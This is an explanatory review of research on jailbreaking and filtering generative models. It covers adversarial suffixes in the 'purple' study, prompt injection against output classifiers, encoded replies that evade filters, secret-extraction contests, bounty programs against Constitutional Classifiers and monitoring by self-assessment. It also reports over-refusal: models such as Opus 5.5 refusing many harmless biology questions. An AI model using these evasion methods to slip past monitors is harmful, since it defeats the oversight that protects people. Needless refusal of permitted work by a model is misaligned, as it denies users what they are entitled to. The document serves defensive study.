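Xiang and colleagues also tested how the attacker's freedom affects success by running seven attacks after erasing Van Gogh's style. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that one of these attacks, PEZ, doesn't need access to the generator. It succeeded at most 5% of the time against eight earlier erasure methods. TINA+, which has access to the model and uses no text, succeeded between 46% and 74% of the time. The erasure method STEREO withstood every prompt attack and let through only 4% of artificial-word attacks, but TINA+ recovered the style in 46% of cases. Erasure is therefore much easier to defend against someone who can only type prompts into a website than against someone who has downloaded the model.

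VisualErase, their own method, works on pictures instead of words. They take a picture that shows the concept and make an edited copy without it, for example with clothes added or a different face. They then train the model to turn a noisy version of the original into the edited copy, both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Across the seven attacks, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh's style, 0.1% for nudity and 8% for one celebrity, Taylor Swift.

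These are the lowest rates so far, and the broad category did better than the single person. But all seven are existing attacks, and STEREO also looked secure until someone tried an attack without words. An attack designed for VisualErase would be a harder test.

### The cost to neighboring pictures

An erased model can also look robust because it has become worse at generating images. In the *AEGIS* tests, only 6% of UnlearnDiffAtk attacks got a model to generate churches after a method called SH had erased that concept, but the model's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 17 to 68. *AEGIS* left SH out of its nudity comparison for that reason. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with STEREO, which kept only about 52% accuracy on unrelated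 concepts, compared with 81% for the paper's own method.

A wider safety margin around the erased concept does more damage to other concepts. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that training against more attack prompts made nudity erasure more robust but distorted more of the other concepts, the same trade-off as raising a hash threshold.

A small target also doesn't guarantee clean removal. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025), objects that take up little of the picture were harder to erase for every method tested, while styles, which affect the whole picture, seemed easier. Erasing an object may also remove similar ones that the defender wants to keep. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* shows several models that could no longer draw tow trucks after garbage trucks were erased.

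## Forbidding one word or one dangerous request in a language model

Some results on image generators depended on the definition of nudity or of Van Gogh's style. A ban on a single word has little such ambiguity. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) forbade language models to output "purple" or "Purple", then tried to make them output it.

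Kim and colleagues chose a trivial rule, forbidding the word "purple", to separate two ways in which a defense can fail. A defender needs a definition of unsafe output and a means of enforcing it. The definition is at fault if a chatbot helps with a new kind of fraud that its rules don't cover, while the enforcement is at fault if the chatbot gives a reply that the rules clearly forbid. They write $\mathcal{D}^*$ for the outputs that really are unsafe and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for those that the defender's definition covers. For "purple" the two sets are identical, so every failure is a failure of enforcement.

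### Training a model not to say "purple"

Kim and colleagues tested three small open models from 2023: Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions containing the forbidden word, on subjects from sport to fairy tales, and the researchers kept 285 for testing. Their attacker could see everything about the model, including its weights. The table gives the defense success rate, the share of test questions on which the model avoided the word.

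| Training | Test | Defense success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary questions | 10.9–15.1% |
| Preference fine-tuning | Ordinary questions | 100% |
| Preference fine-tuning | Strings optimized against this model | At most 3.5% |
| Adversarial training added | More strings optimized against the previous model | 100% |
| Adversarial training added | Strings optimized against this model | 0–8.7% |

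Preference fine-tuning shows a model two answers to the same question and trains it to favor one, in this case the answer without "purple". The training worked perfectly until the attacker added a string of text to the end of each question. A search program had built the string piece by piece, keeping whatever made the model more likely to begin its answer with "purple". The program used only ten questions to build the string, but it succeeded on nearly all the test questions.

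Kim and colleagues then trained the models on questions with such strings attached. The trained models resisted every string the program had prepared against the original models, including strings not used in training. Testing only those strings would have made the defence look completely successful. But when the program searched again, against the trained models, Llama-IT avoided the word on only 8.7% of questions, Llama-2-chat on 7.7% and Vicuna on none.

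Attackers got Llama-2-chat to produce the forbidden word only after removing the standard formatting that surrounds a user's message. Until then, their attacks produced at best the word in odd mixtures of capital and small letters, which the rule as written allows. So even this definition was slightly narrower than what most people would mean by a ban on the word.

Adversarial training against one kind of attack also made the models less reliable at following the rule in French. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple. After preference fine-tuning on English questions, all three models avoided it at least 98% of the time. After adversarial training, the rate fell to 73% for Llama-2-chat, 68% for Llama-IT and 25% for Vicuna.

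Each defense generally made the attacker work harder. The table shows the length of the attack string in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number of search steps.

| Model | No defense | Preference fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
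| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, without the formatting |

Adversarial training made the search 23 times as long for Llama-IT. Vicuna was the exception, with half as many steps after the training. The average search took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-center graphics card, and renting the card for that long probably costs tens of dollars. The attacker pays this once and can reuse the string on many questions.

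Defenses that inspect or rewrite the question did little better against adaptive attacks. Rewording every question before it reached the model stopped at least 99.6% of the optimized attacks, and rejecting unnatural-looking text stopped all of them. When the attacks were adapted to the defense, rewording stopped only 10% to 38% of them, and rejecting unnatural-looking text stopped 0% to 24%. Kim and colleagues argue that such defenses will always leave gaps, because they check the input while the rule concerns the output.

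### Why a simple output check works, and when it stops working

A few lines of ordinary code can enforce the ban. The program reads the model's answer $L(x)$ to the question $x$ before the user does, and replaces it if it breaks the rule:

$$L'(x) = \begin{cases} L(x) & \text{if } L(x) \notin \hat{\mathcal{D}} \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$L'(x)$ is never in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, whatever the attacker types, because an attacker who manipulates the model still can't manipulate a search for six letters. The only unsafe outputs that can get through are those in $\mathcal{D}^*$ but not in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, and for "purple" there are none. The check slows output because the system has to hold back text until the program has scanned it.

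The same trick defeats many safety benchmarks. In DecodingTrust, for example, an answer counts as toxic if a particular program scores it as toxic. Kim and colleagues used that program as an output filter, and measured toxicity fell from between 32% and 92%, depending on the model, to zero. Scores on a reading test didn't change. This result shows only that the filter matches the grader, because they are the same program. Another benchmark's grader worked much worse as a filter, rejecting 64% of Llama-2-chat's answers on the reading test, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

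An output can pass a word check and still convey the word's meaning. When Kim and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model what red and blue make, it described a color between the two without naming it. That answer passes the check, but it would break a rule against revealing the color. *LLM Censorship* (2023) turns this into an impossibility argument. Suppose a text is forbidden because of what a reader can learn from it, and somebody encrypts it with a key the reader has. The reader can learn just as much from the encrypted text, so it should be forbidden too. But a filter that sees only the output can't determine whether a string is harmless or an encoded version of something forbidden.

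A filter can still be useful even though the argument rules out a perfect one. The attack works only if the model can do the encoding, and a defender can block text that no filter can read, though this will also block some harmless text. A filter can also read the user's request along with the reply. But it still has to judge meaning, which usually requires another language model, and that model can also be attacked.

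### One dangerous request

Wang and colleagues chose bomb-making partly because a word filter could not solve it. Their rubric counts a reply as harmful only if three conditions hold. The reply must contain accurate, specific technical information that goes well beyond an encyclopedia's basic description. That information must be new, not repeated from what the user typed. And the conversation as a whole must give a middle-school student enough information to build a device that could easily kill someone. The rubric excludes firearms, nuclear weapons and devices that kill by fire or poison.

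The attacker can read the instructions given to the model and to any classifier guarding it, and can see the probabilities of the most likely next words, but can't see the weights. This is more access than most users of a commercial chatbot have, but less than the attacker had in the Purple Problem. The attacker can spend up to $2,000 on queries.

The researchers judged the replies themselves, because any automatic judge could also serve as a perfect filter, as the toxicity scorer did. At least two of them had to agree on borderline cases. They could not read every reply, so they used a count of suspicious words to choose which ones to read. Some of the attack success rates are therefore lower bounds.

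The first group of defenses consisted of models trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues attacked them with 321 known jailbreaks, an attacker model that rewrote its requests after each failure, and a hand-written request about one type of device. Where they could, they also searched randomly for strings to add to the request. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Hand-written request | Known jailbreaks | Automatic rewriting | Random search |
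|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0% | 0.03% | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20% | 0% | 0.12% | – |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 2.06% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 0% | 0.42% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 90% | 6.54% | 1.04% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 100% | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained GPT-3.5, version 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
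| Adversarially trained GPT-3.5, version 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained GPT-3.5, version 3 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three adversarially trained versions had progressively more attacks in their training data. Random search succeeded less often against each successive version, but the hand-written request succeeded more often. This resembles the French result, though each figure for the hand-written request comes from only ten replies.

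The other defenses were classifiers that read a model's reply, and in some cases the request too, and block the reply if it looks harmful. To measure the overblocking rate a defender would have to accept, Wang and colleagues made the classifier stricter until it caught every successful attack, then counted how many ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a standard collection, it blocked.

| Classifier | Hand-written request | Known jailbreaks | Automatic rewriting | Random search | Prompt injection |
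|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2, short prompt | 21.73% | 0% | 5.83% | 38.26% | 37.88% |
| LlamaGuard 2, full prompt | 18.26% | 0% | 6.45% | 23.47% | 36.52% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 96.39% | 0% | 0.35% | 100% | 30.68% |
| HarmBench, Llama | 6.08% | 0% | 0.25% | 30.56% | 65.09% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues' own | 0.12% | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

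Prompt injection here means getting the model to write text that misleads the classifier reading it. This attack broke all five existing classifiers but not Wang and colleagues' own, which prompts GPT-4o to work through a checklist. The random-search figure for their classifier is less reliable than it looks, because they ran the search on a version built on GPT-3.5 to save money.

They also invited the public to attack their classifier. In over 3,000 attempts, people found six attacks that worked, and the researchers used these to improve the classifier's instructions. One of the 321 known jailbreaks beat the classifier consistently, which accounts for the 100% in the bottom row.

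### What should count as a breach?

Wang and colleagues count a model as breached if any attack succeeds, and a classifier as breached if stopping the attacks requires an overblocking rate above 5%. By these standards, every defense in both tables failed.

A model passes only if it has no failures. Claude 3 Sonnet failed because of two replies out of ten to a single hand-written request, and no other attack in the table succeeded against it. One jailbreak can also decide a classifier's result, because the classifier must be strict enough to catch the hardest one. Wang and colleagues' classifier answers yes or no and has no strictness setting, so the only way to stop the jailbreak it missed is to block everything. Its attack success rate would be 1 in 321, or 0.3%. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on about 21 of the same 321 jailbreaks, yet in the tables its 6.54% looks far better than the classifier's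 100%.

All five existing classifiers would still fail if the 5% limit were raised to 35%, because each has at least one figure above 36%. For a product that millions of people use, 5% is already lenient toward the defender, because dangerous requests are so rare.

Whether zero tolerance is reasonable depends on the attacker. If people try a few jailbreaks they found online and give up, a system that stops 320 out of 321 prevents almost all the harm. But if somebody publishes the one that works, everyone can use it, and blocking the other 320 no longer helps.

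The data show that narrowing did not solve the problem, because no defense withstood all the attacks. Narrowing may have lowered the attack success rate, since the known jailbreaks never worked on five of the seven standard models and about one attempt in 500 succeeded in the public challenge. But Wang and colleagues never tested the same defenses on a broad set of forbidden behaviors with the same attacks and the same standard of harm, so the study can't confirm that narrowing lowered the rate.

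The strict rubric could explain the low success rates by itself, since a looser one would count more of the same replies as harmful. Most of the defenses also weren't narrow. The companies had trained their models to refuse harmful requests of all kinds, and LlamaGuard is a general filter. According to an appendix, even the adversarial training data left out bomb-making, though the main text says it was included. So the study mostly tested general defenses on a narrow task. A matched comparison would require building one defense for bomb-making alone and another for, say, 20 forbidden behaviors, using the same underlying model, and then attacking both with bomb-making requests on the same budget.

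The best evidence for narrowing is the classifier that Wang and colleagues wrote specifically for this task. It resisted a prompt injection that defeated a HarmBench classifier also built on GPT-4o. But they had revised it repeatedly in response to attacks and given it special protection against injections, so its narrow subject may have had little to do with its success.

Its history does suggest one way a narrow target can help. An earlier version flagged only replies that clearly met the rubric, and it missed harmful replies that people found in the public challenge. The later version flags help with any single step of building a bomb, long before a reply meets the rubric, and it caught the replies that the earlier one had missed. The defender enforced a broader rule than the one that mattered, like the detector in the geometry section whose boundary lies outside the target set. Because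 ordinary requests rarely concern bomb-making, the broader rule blocked only 0.12% of them. The rate is probably higher for chemistry teachers, mining engineers and military historians, but the study did not measure it for these groups.

### Keeping one secret

Secret-keeping contests test another kind of narrow rule. The organizers put a secret in a model's hidden instructions, and players try to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which the secret was a random code of six letters and digits. Teams defended GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 with written instructions, a filter in ordinary code and a filter that used a language model. A usefulness test excluded defenses that refused everything, and 44 defenses remained.

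Attackers held 137,063 chats with these defenses, and 4% of the chats revealed the secret. All 44 defenses failed at least once. As with the bomb-making study, which figure matters depends on whether the reader cares about the average attempt or the best one. Attacks succeeded more often in longer chats. By the contest's figures, about 3% of chats with one attacker message revealed the secret, compared with about 11% of those with four to seven.

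An output check works perfectly for "purple", but it failed here even though the filters knew the exact string they had to block, because this rule protects information. A six-character code has about 57 billion possibilities, and 36 truthful yes-or-no answers can identify the right one without containing any part of it. Attackers in the contest got models to give the secret in forms that the filters didn't recognise. Some filters also helped attackers confirm a guess without using up a scored attempt, because a defense could respond differently when the real secret was in the output. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder still for vaguer targets, such as misinformation.

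The winning defenders added fake secrets to mislead attackers. This worked for a while, but the fakes never changed, and persistent attackers learned to recognise them.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a similar game made by their employer, the security company Lakera. The game randomly assigned players to a general chatbot, a chatbot limited to certain topics or a tool that only summarized text. Each guarded a password behind levels of increasingly strong defenses. The players sent 279,675 prompts in late 2024. With GPT-4 as the model, they got past an average of 1.73 levels of the general chatbot, 1.37 of the topic chatbot and 1.28 of the summarizer. The other two models also did best as summarizers and worst as general chatbots.

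Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence, but it concerns a different kind of narrowing. The secret was equally narrow in all three versions, but the summarizer and the topic chatbot would do fewer things for any user, so they had to refuse a larger set of requests. The pattern also reversed at the hardest level, where 2.9% of the players who reached it beat the general chatbot, compared with 6.3% for the summarizer and 6.4% for the topic chatbot. Players had to pass all the earlier levels to get that far, so the harder versions probably let through a more skilled group.

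In Lakera's data, ending a session after three suspicious messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that every other defense had missed. This defense does not require a better definition of the secret, but it would also end the sessions of legitimate users whose requests look suspicious.

### Newer models

Models have since become much better at keeping secrets. OpenAI (2025) reported that, in a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 got perfect scores on a standard password test. Some models still failed a harder version. In one case, Opus 4's written reasoning identified the request as an attempt to extract the password and concluded that the reply should be empty, but the reply revealed the password.

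An informal contest in 2026 invited the public to attack a single system. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the target, an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 with a file of secrets, an email address and about 15 lines of security instructions. The contest's website, hackmyclaw (2026), offered $1,000 to the first person to obtain the file's contents. In three days about 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, and none of them succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the total had reached 6,000 attempts by June without a leak. At the 4% success rate of the 2024 contest, about 240 of those attempts would have worked.

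The conditions favored the defender, though. Most senders tried once and got little or no reply, so they couldn't adjust as attackers in the earlier contests had. The assistant also noted in its memory that it seemed to be part of a security exercise, and it started to skip suspicious emails. Even if all 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an attacker with 1,400 tries would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

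An OpenAI study that gave attackers more feedback comes closest to repeating the Purple Problem. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on simple rules that code can check, such as never using a banned word or never revealing a PIN. During training, another language model kept devising new attacks against the current version. Afterwards, 127 paid workers attacked the models, refining their attempts as they went. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and rule.

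| System | Workers' success rate | Success rate per attempt | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After training, with a second copy checking replies | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

These are averages over 19 types of rule, some of which require something, such as a particular word, instead of forbidding it. They are also success rates for individual workers, and about 14 workers attacked each rule. If each worker had the same independent chance of success, at least one would break a given rule 82% of the time after training and 65% of the time with the checker. The real figures are probably lower, since successes tend to cluster on the weaker rules.

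Adversarial training worked better here than it did for "purple", where adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 90% of questions. But the workers couldn't see the model's weights or run an optimizer on them, so the improvement may be due as much to the weaker attacker as to the better model. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished system, its success rate kept climbing, though more slowly when a second copy of the model checked the replies.

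Training on narrow rules also risked making the model refuse too much, because a model can protect every password by refusing any request that mentions one. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless look-alikes, such as a password that the instructions say is not confidential. Without these, average resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

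When training included the look-alikes, the model also improved on tests well beyond the 19 rules. Given a written safety policy, it gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time on a broad set of sensitive conversations, down from 6.6% before training, and remained about as helpful. Its score against attacks hidden in web pages and other outside material rose from 44% to 100%. Both test sets were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The gain also came from practice in putting the developer's instructions above the user's, which applies to broad policies as much as to a ban on one word. Production filters for chemical and biological weapons, such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), instead put separate classifiers around the model.

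## Filters for weapons information in deployed models

Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse requests for help with weapons. It also runs classifiers that detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cut off the conversation. This target is broader than the one in the 2024 tests, where every defense failed to stop models from helping to build a bomb, but it is narrow compared with everything Claude should refuse.

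### Written rules and synthetic examples

Each classifier learns from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many questions and answers for each kind of content on the list, and Anthropic adds variety by translating some of them and rewriting others in the style of known jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes training one classifier on these examples to screen requests and another to screen replies. The training data also include harmless questions from a contractor, to teach the classifiers not to block too much.

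In learning theory, rare targets pose a problem because random data contain few examples of them. The method avoids this problem because Anthropic can generate as many examples as it wants of both permitted and prohibited content. When an attacker finds a gap, Anthropic can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

### Two tests with outside attackers

In the first test, in 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would get its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But a technique that worked on only nine of the questions would have counted as a failure. Any detector can also look strong if its operator accepts enough false alarms, and the prototype refused too many harmless questions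 for real use.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more often with the classifiers than without them. This difference, about 19 refusals, was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. The jailbreaks were a fixed set, though, so none were revised in response to what the classifiers blocked.

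People could adapt their attacks in the public trial of February 2025. It lasted a week and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because many people worked at once, the 3,700 hours of effort that produced this one universal jailbreak took less than a week.

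Anthropic points out that the trial made attacks easier in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix gaps.

### A cheaper filter in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers had found past the 2025 design. They could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would not detect it. The second method is a practical case of the encryption argument in *LLM Censorship*. Disguising its answers makes the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of advanced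 science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another.

The new design reads each reply together with the request that led to it. Running a large classifier on every conversation would be expensive, so a much simpler test, called a linear probe, screens them first. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of harm:

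$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \psi + b).$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations at the current point in the text, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum takes almost no extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. In training, the probe's scores are averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word is not enough to flag a whole conversation.

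When the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it only passes conversations on. The pair also withstood recorded jailbreaks better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

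Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and three others. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table also shows how many attacks reached that level of detail on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight | Production traffic refused |
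|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreaks. A zero in the fourth column does not guarantee that a system has no universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

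One vulnerability is also too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If every attempt had the same chance of finding one, one or none would turn up by luck about 12% of the time at that rate, and almost half the time at the third system's rate. There is much better evidence that the final system adds little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1%.

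Most of the reported drop in overblocking came from something other than the two-stage design. When Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% figure was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Hours of human effort are becoming a less useful measure of security. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes an automated attacker that competed with the best human entries in bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated attacker won 23 of 24 contests and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Because the comparison is only with the best human attempt,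 it doesn't show how close the automated attacker came to a universal jailbreak. But it suggests that 1,700 hours of unsuccessful human attacks would be less reassuring if attackers had a similar tool.

### Narrow targets or concentrated effort?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tests the safeguards of several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The expert exploited a publicly known weakness in the first system but needed a new attack for the second. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

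The 40-fold difference must come from the defenses rather than from a narrower target for the attacker, because both attacks were aimed at biological misuse. AISI credits new kinds of safety training, extra monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

In another AISI comparison, which is more relevant to breadth, experts attacking the same model needed much more time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. But companies have built monitoring systems especially for biology, so it had an extra layer of defense that the other subjects lacked. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that a company puts into them. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a separate competition, a model's score on a general test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation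 in how well it resisted attack.

According to AISI, some kinds of misuse may be easier to defend against because they have few harmless counterparts, so a defender can block them broadly without hurting legitimate users. This is the geometric advantage of a rare, well-separated target, which leaves room for a wide safety margin. But biology is a poor example, because it is among the best defended subjects even though dangerous biology borders on a great deal of medicine and research. Concentrated effort more likely explains most of the difference.

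A narrow target may still let a company concentrate its effort. Red-teamers can attack the same eight questions for months, and a few experts can review the rules for one subject. But a narrow specification leaves out some dangers. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said its standard did not require strong assurance against routes to such weapons other than those it had focused on. It considered the other routes less likely but acknowledged that it was uncertain about this.

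No published study appears to vary breadth alone. A matched comparison like the one outlined for bomb-making would work here too if the narrow and broad classifiers had the same number of biology examples and the same overblocking rate on ordinary traffic. If they instead had the same total number of examples, the narrow one could have many times more biology examples, and the experiment would again fail to separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of effort.

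### The border with legitimate science

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, with filters that initially blocked almost all biology queries, because its tests showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months.

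When the filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology but can still give the user some help. Each false alarm therefore does less harm, which makes a wider safety margin easier to tolerate. The margin was still unpopular, and one observer mocked Fable 5 as too restrictive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

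In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to Opus 5, the weaker model. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked because they have both beneficial and harmful uses. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

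In this update, Anthropic moved the filter's boundary closer to the dangerous material, which reduced the safety margin. This did not narrow the specification, because Anthropic did not change which biology it considers dangerous. The smaller margin could make it easier for an attacker to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Better training examples might offset this, and Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content. But it published no attack success rate from before or after the change, so the effect on security is unknown.

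SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological risks, measures how models handle both permitted and prohibited requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 542 questions in three tiers.

| Tier | Content | Questions | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | A very small set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Only specially vetted testers |
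| Biomedical dual-use research | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | Harmless biology, including safe questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers asked 52 models each question ten times. A model should refuse ordinary users every question in the upper two tiers, which are scored together. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the questions in the lowest tier, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its unnecessary refusals were mostly in subjects close to those it should refuse, so this doesn't mean it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

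The study's combined score can't show whether models generally protect the narrowest tier better than the middle one. Every model usually refused the same ten questions, nine of them from the narrowest tier. But that tier also contained the largest gap, so choosing a small target doesn't ensure that all of it is protected. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one of the tier's themes, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. The same theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the mistakes that the four most cautious models made on dangerous questions.

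Weeks after the first run, Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5%, while the number of harmless questions it answered barely changed. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter around the model, whereas none had in the first run. The questions were the same both times, so a narrower target can't explain the improvement, which fits AISI's view that effort matters most. However, BioTIER's questions are plain and contain no jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether the new filter would resist an attacker.

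Later results show that raising the refusal rate for dangerous questions by the last few percentage points can mean refusing many more harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions in October 2026 but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless questions, and its refusals of dangerous ones had hardly changed. Most of the models that had been best at refusing dangerous questions in the earlier study answered more than 85% of the harmless questions.

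Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused 43% of the harmless questions in BioTIER, which deliberately includes borderline cases, while Anthropic's rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05%. The models and their filters differ, but the choice of questions alone could produce a gap of that size. If one query in 1,000 resembled BioTIER's harmless questions and a filter blocked 43% of those, it would add only 0.043 percentage points to the overall rate. The average refusal rate over all users can therefore be very low even if biologists find the product nearly useless for their work.

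An attacker can also avoid a strict model by choosing a permissive one. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave some substantive answer to 95% of the dangerous questions. The study did not grade these answers for accuracy, so they may be less useful than a stronger model's.

### A monitor for every kind of misuse

Anthropic also runs a much broader system that covers all kinds of potentially harmful requests. After each reply, Claude receives a hidden instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Because Claude has already processed the conversation, the assessment takes little extra computation.

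On Fable 5, self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude harm that both miss. The false-alarm rate is 20 times the rate at which the weapons filter flagged traffic. That would be high for a system that blocked conversations, but self-assessment only marks them for review.

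The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see at once when a live block stops them, and they can then change their approach until something works. When the same system runs in the background, they get no such signal. Each night it groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to Anthropic's safety team.

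Grouping flags by account makes an imprecise detector much more useful. Suppose each innocent conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. An innocent account with ten conversations a day would get three or more flags in a single day about once every 9,000 days. Real flags are not independent, because a toxicologist's conversations, for example, resemble one another somewhat. Some innocent accounts will therefore collect many more flags. But a persistent attacker has to avoid detection repeatedly, rather than get past a live filter just once.

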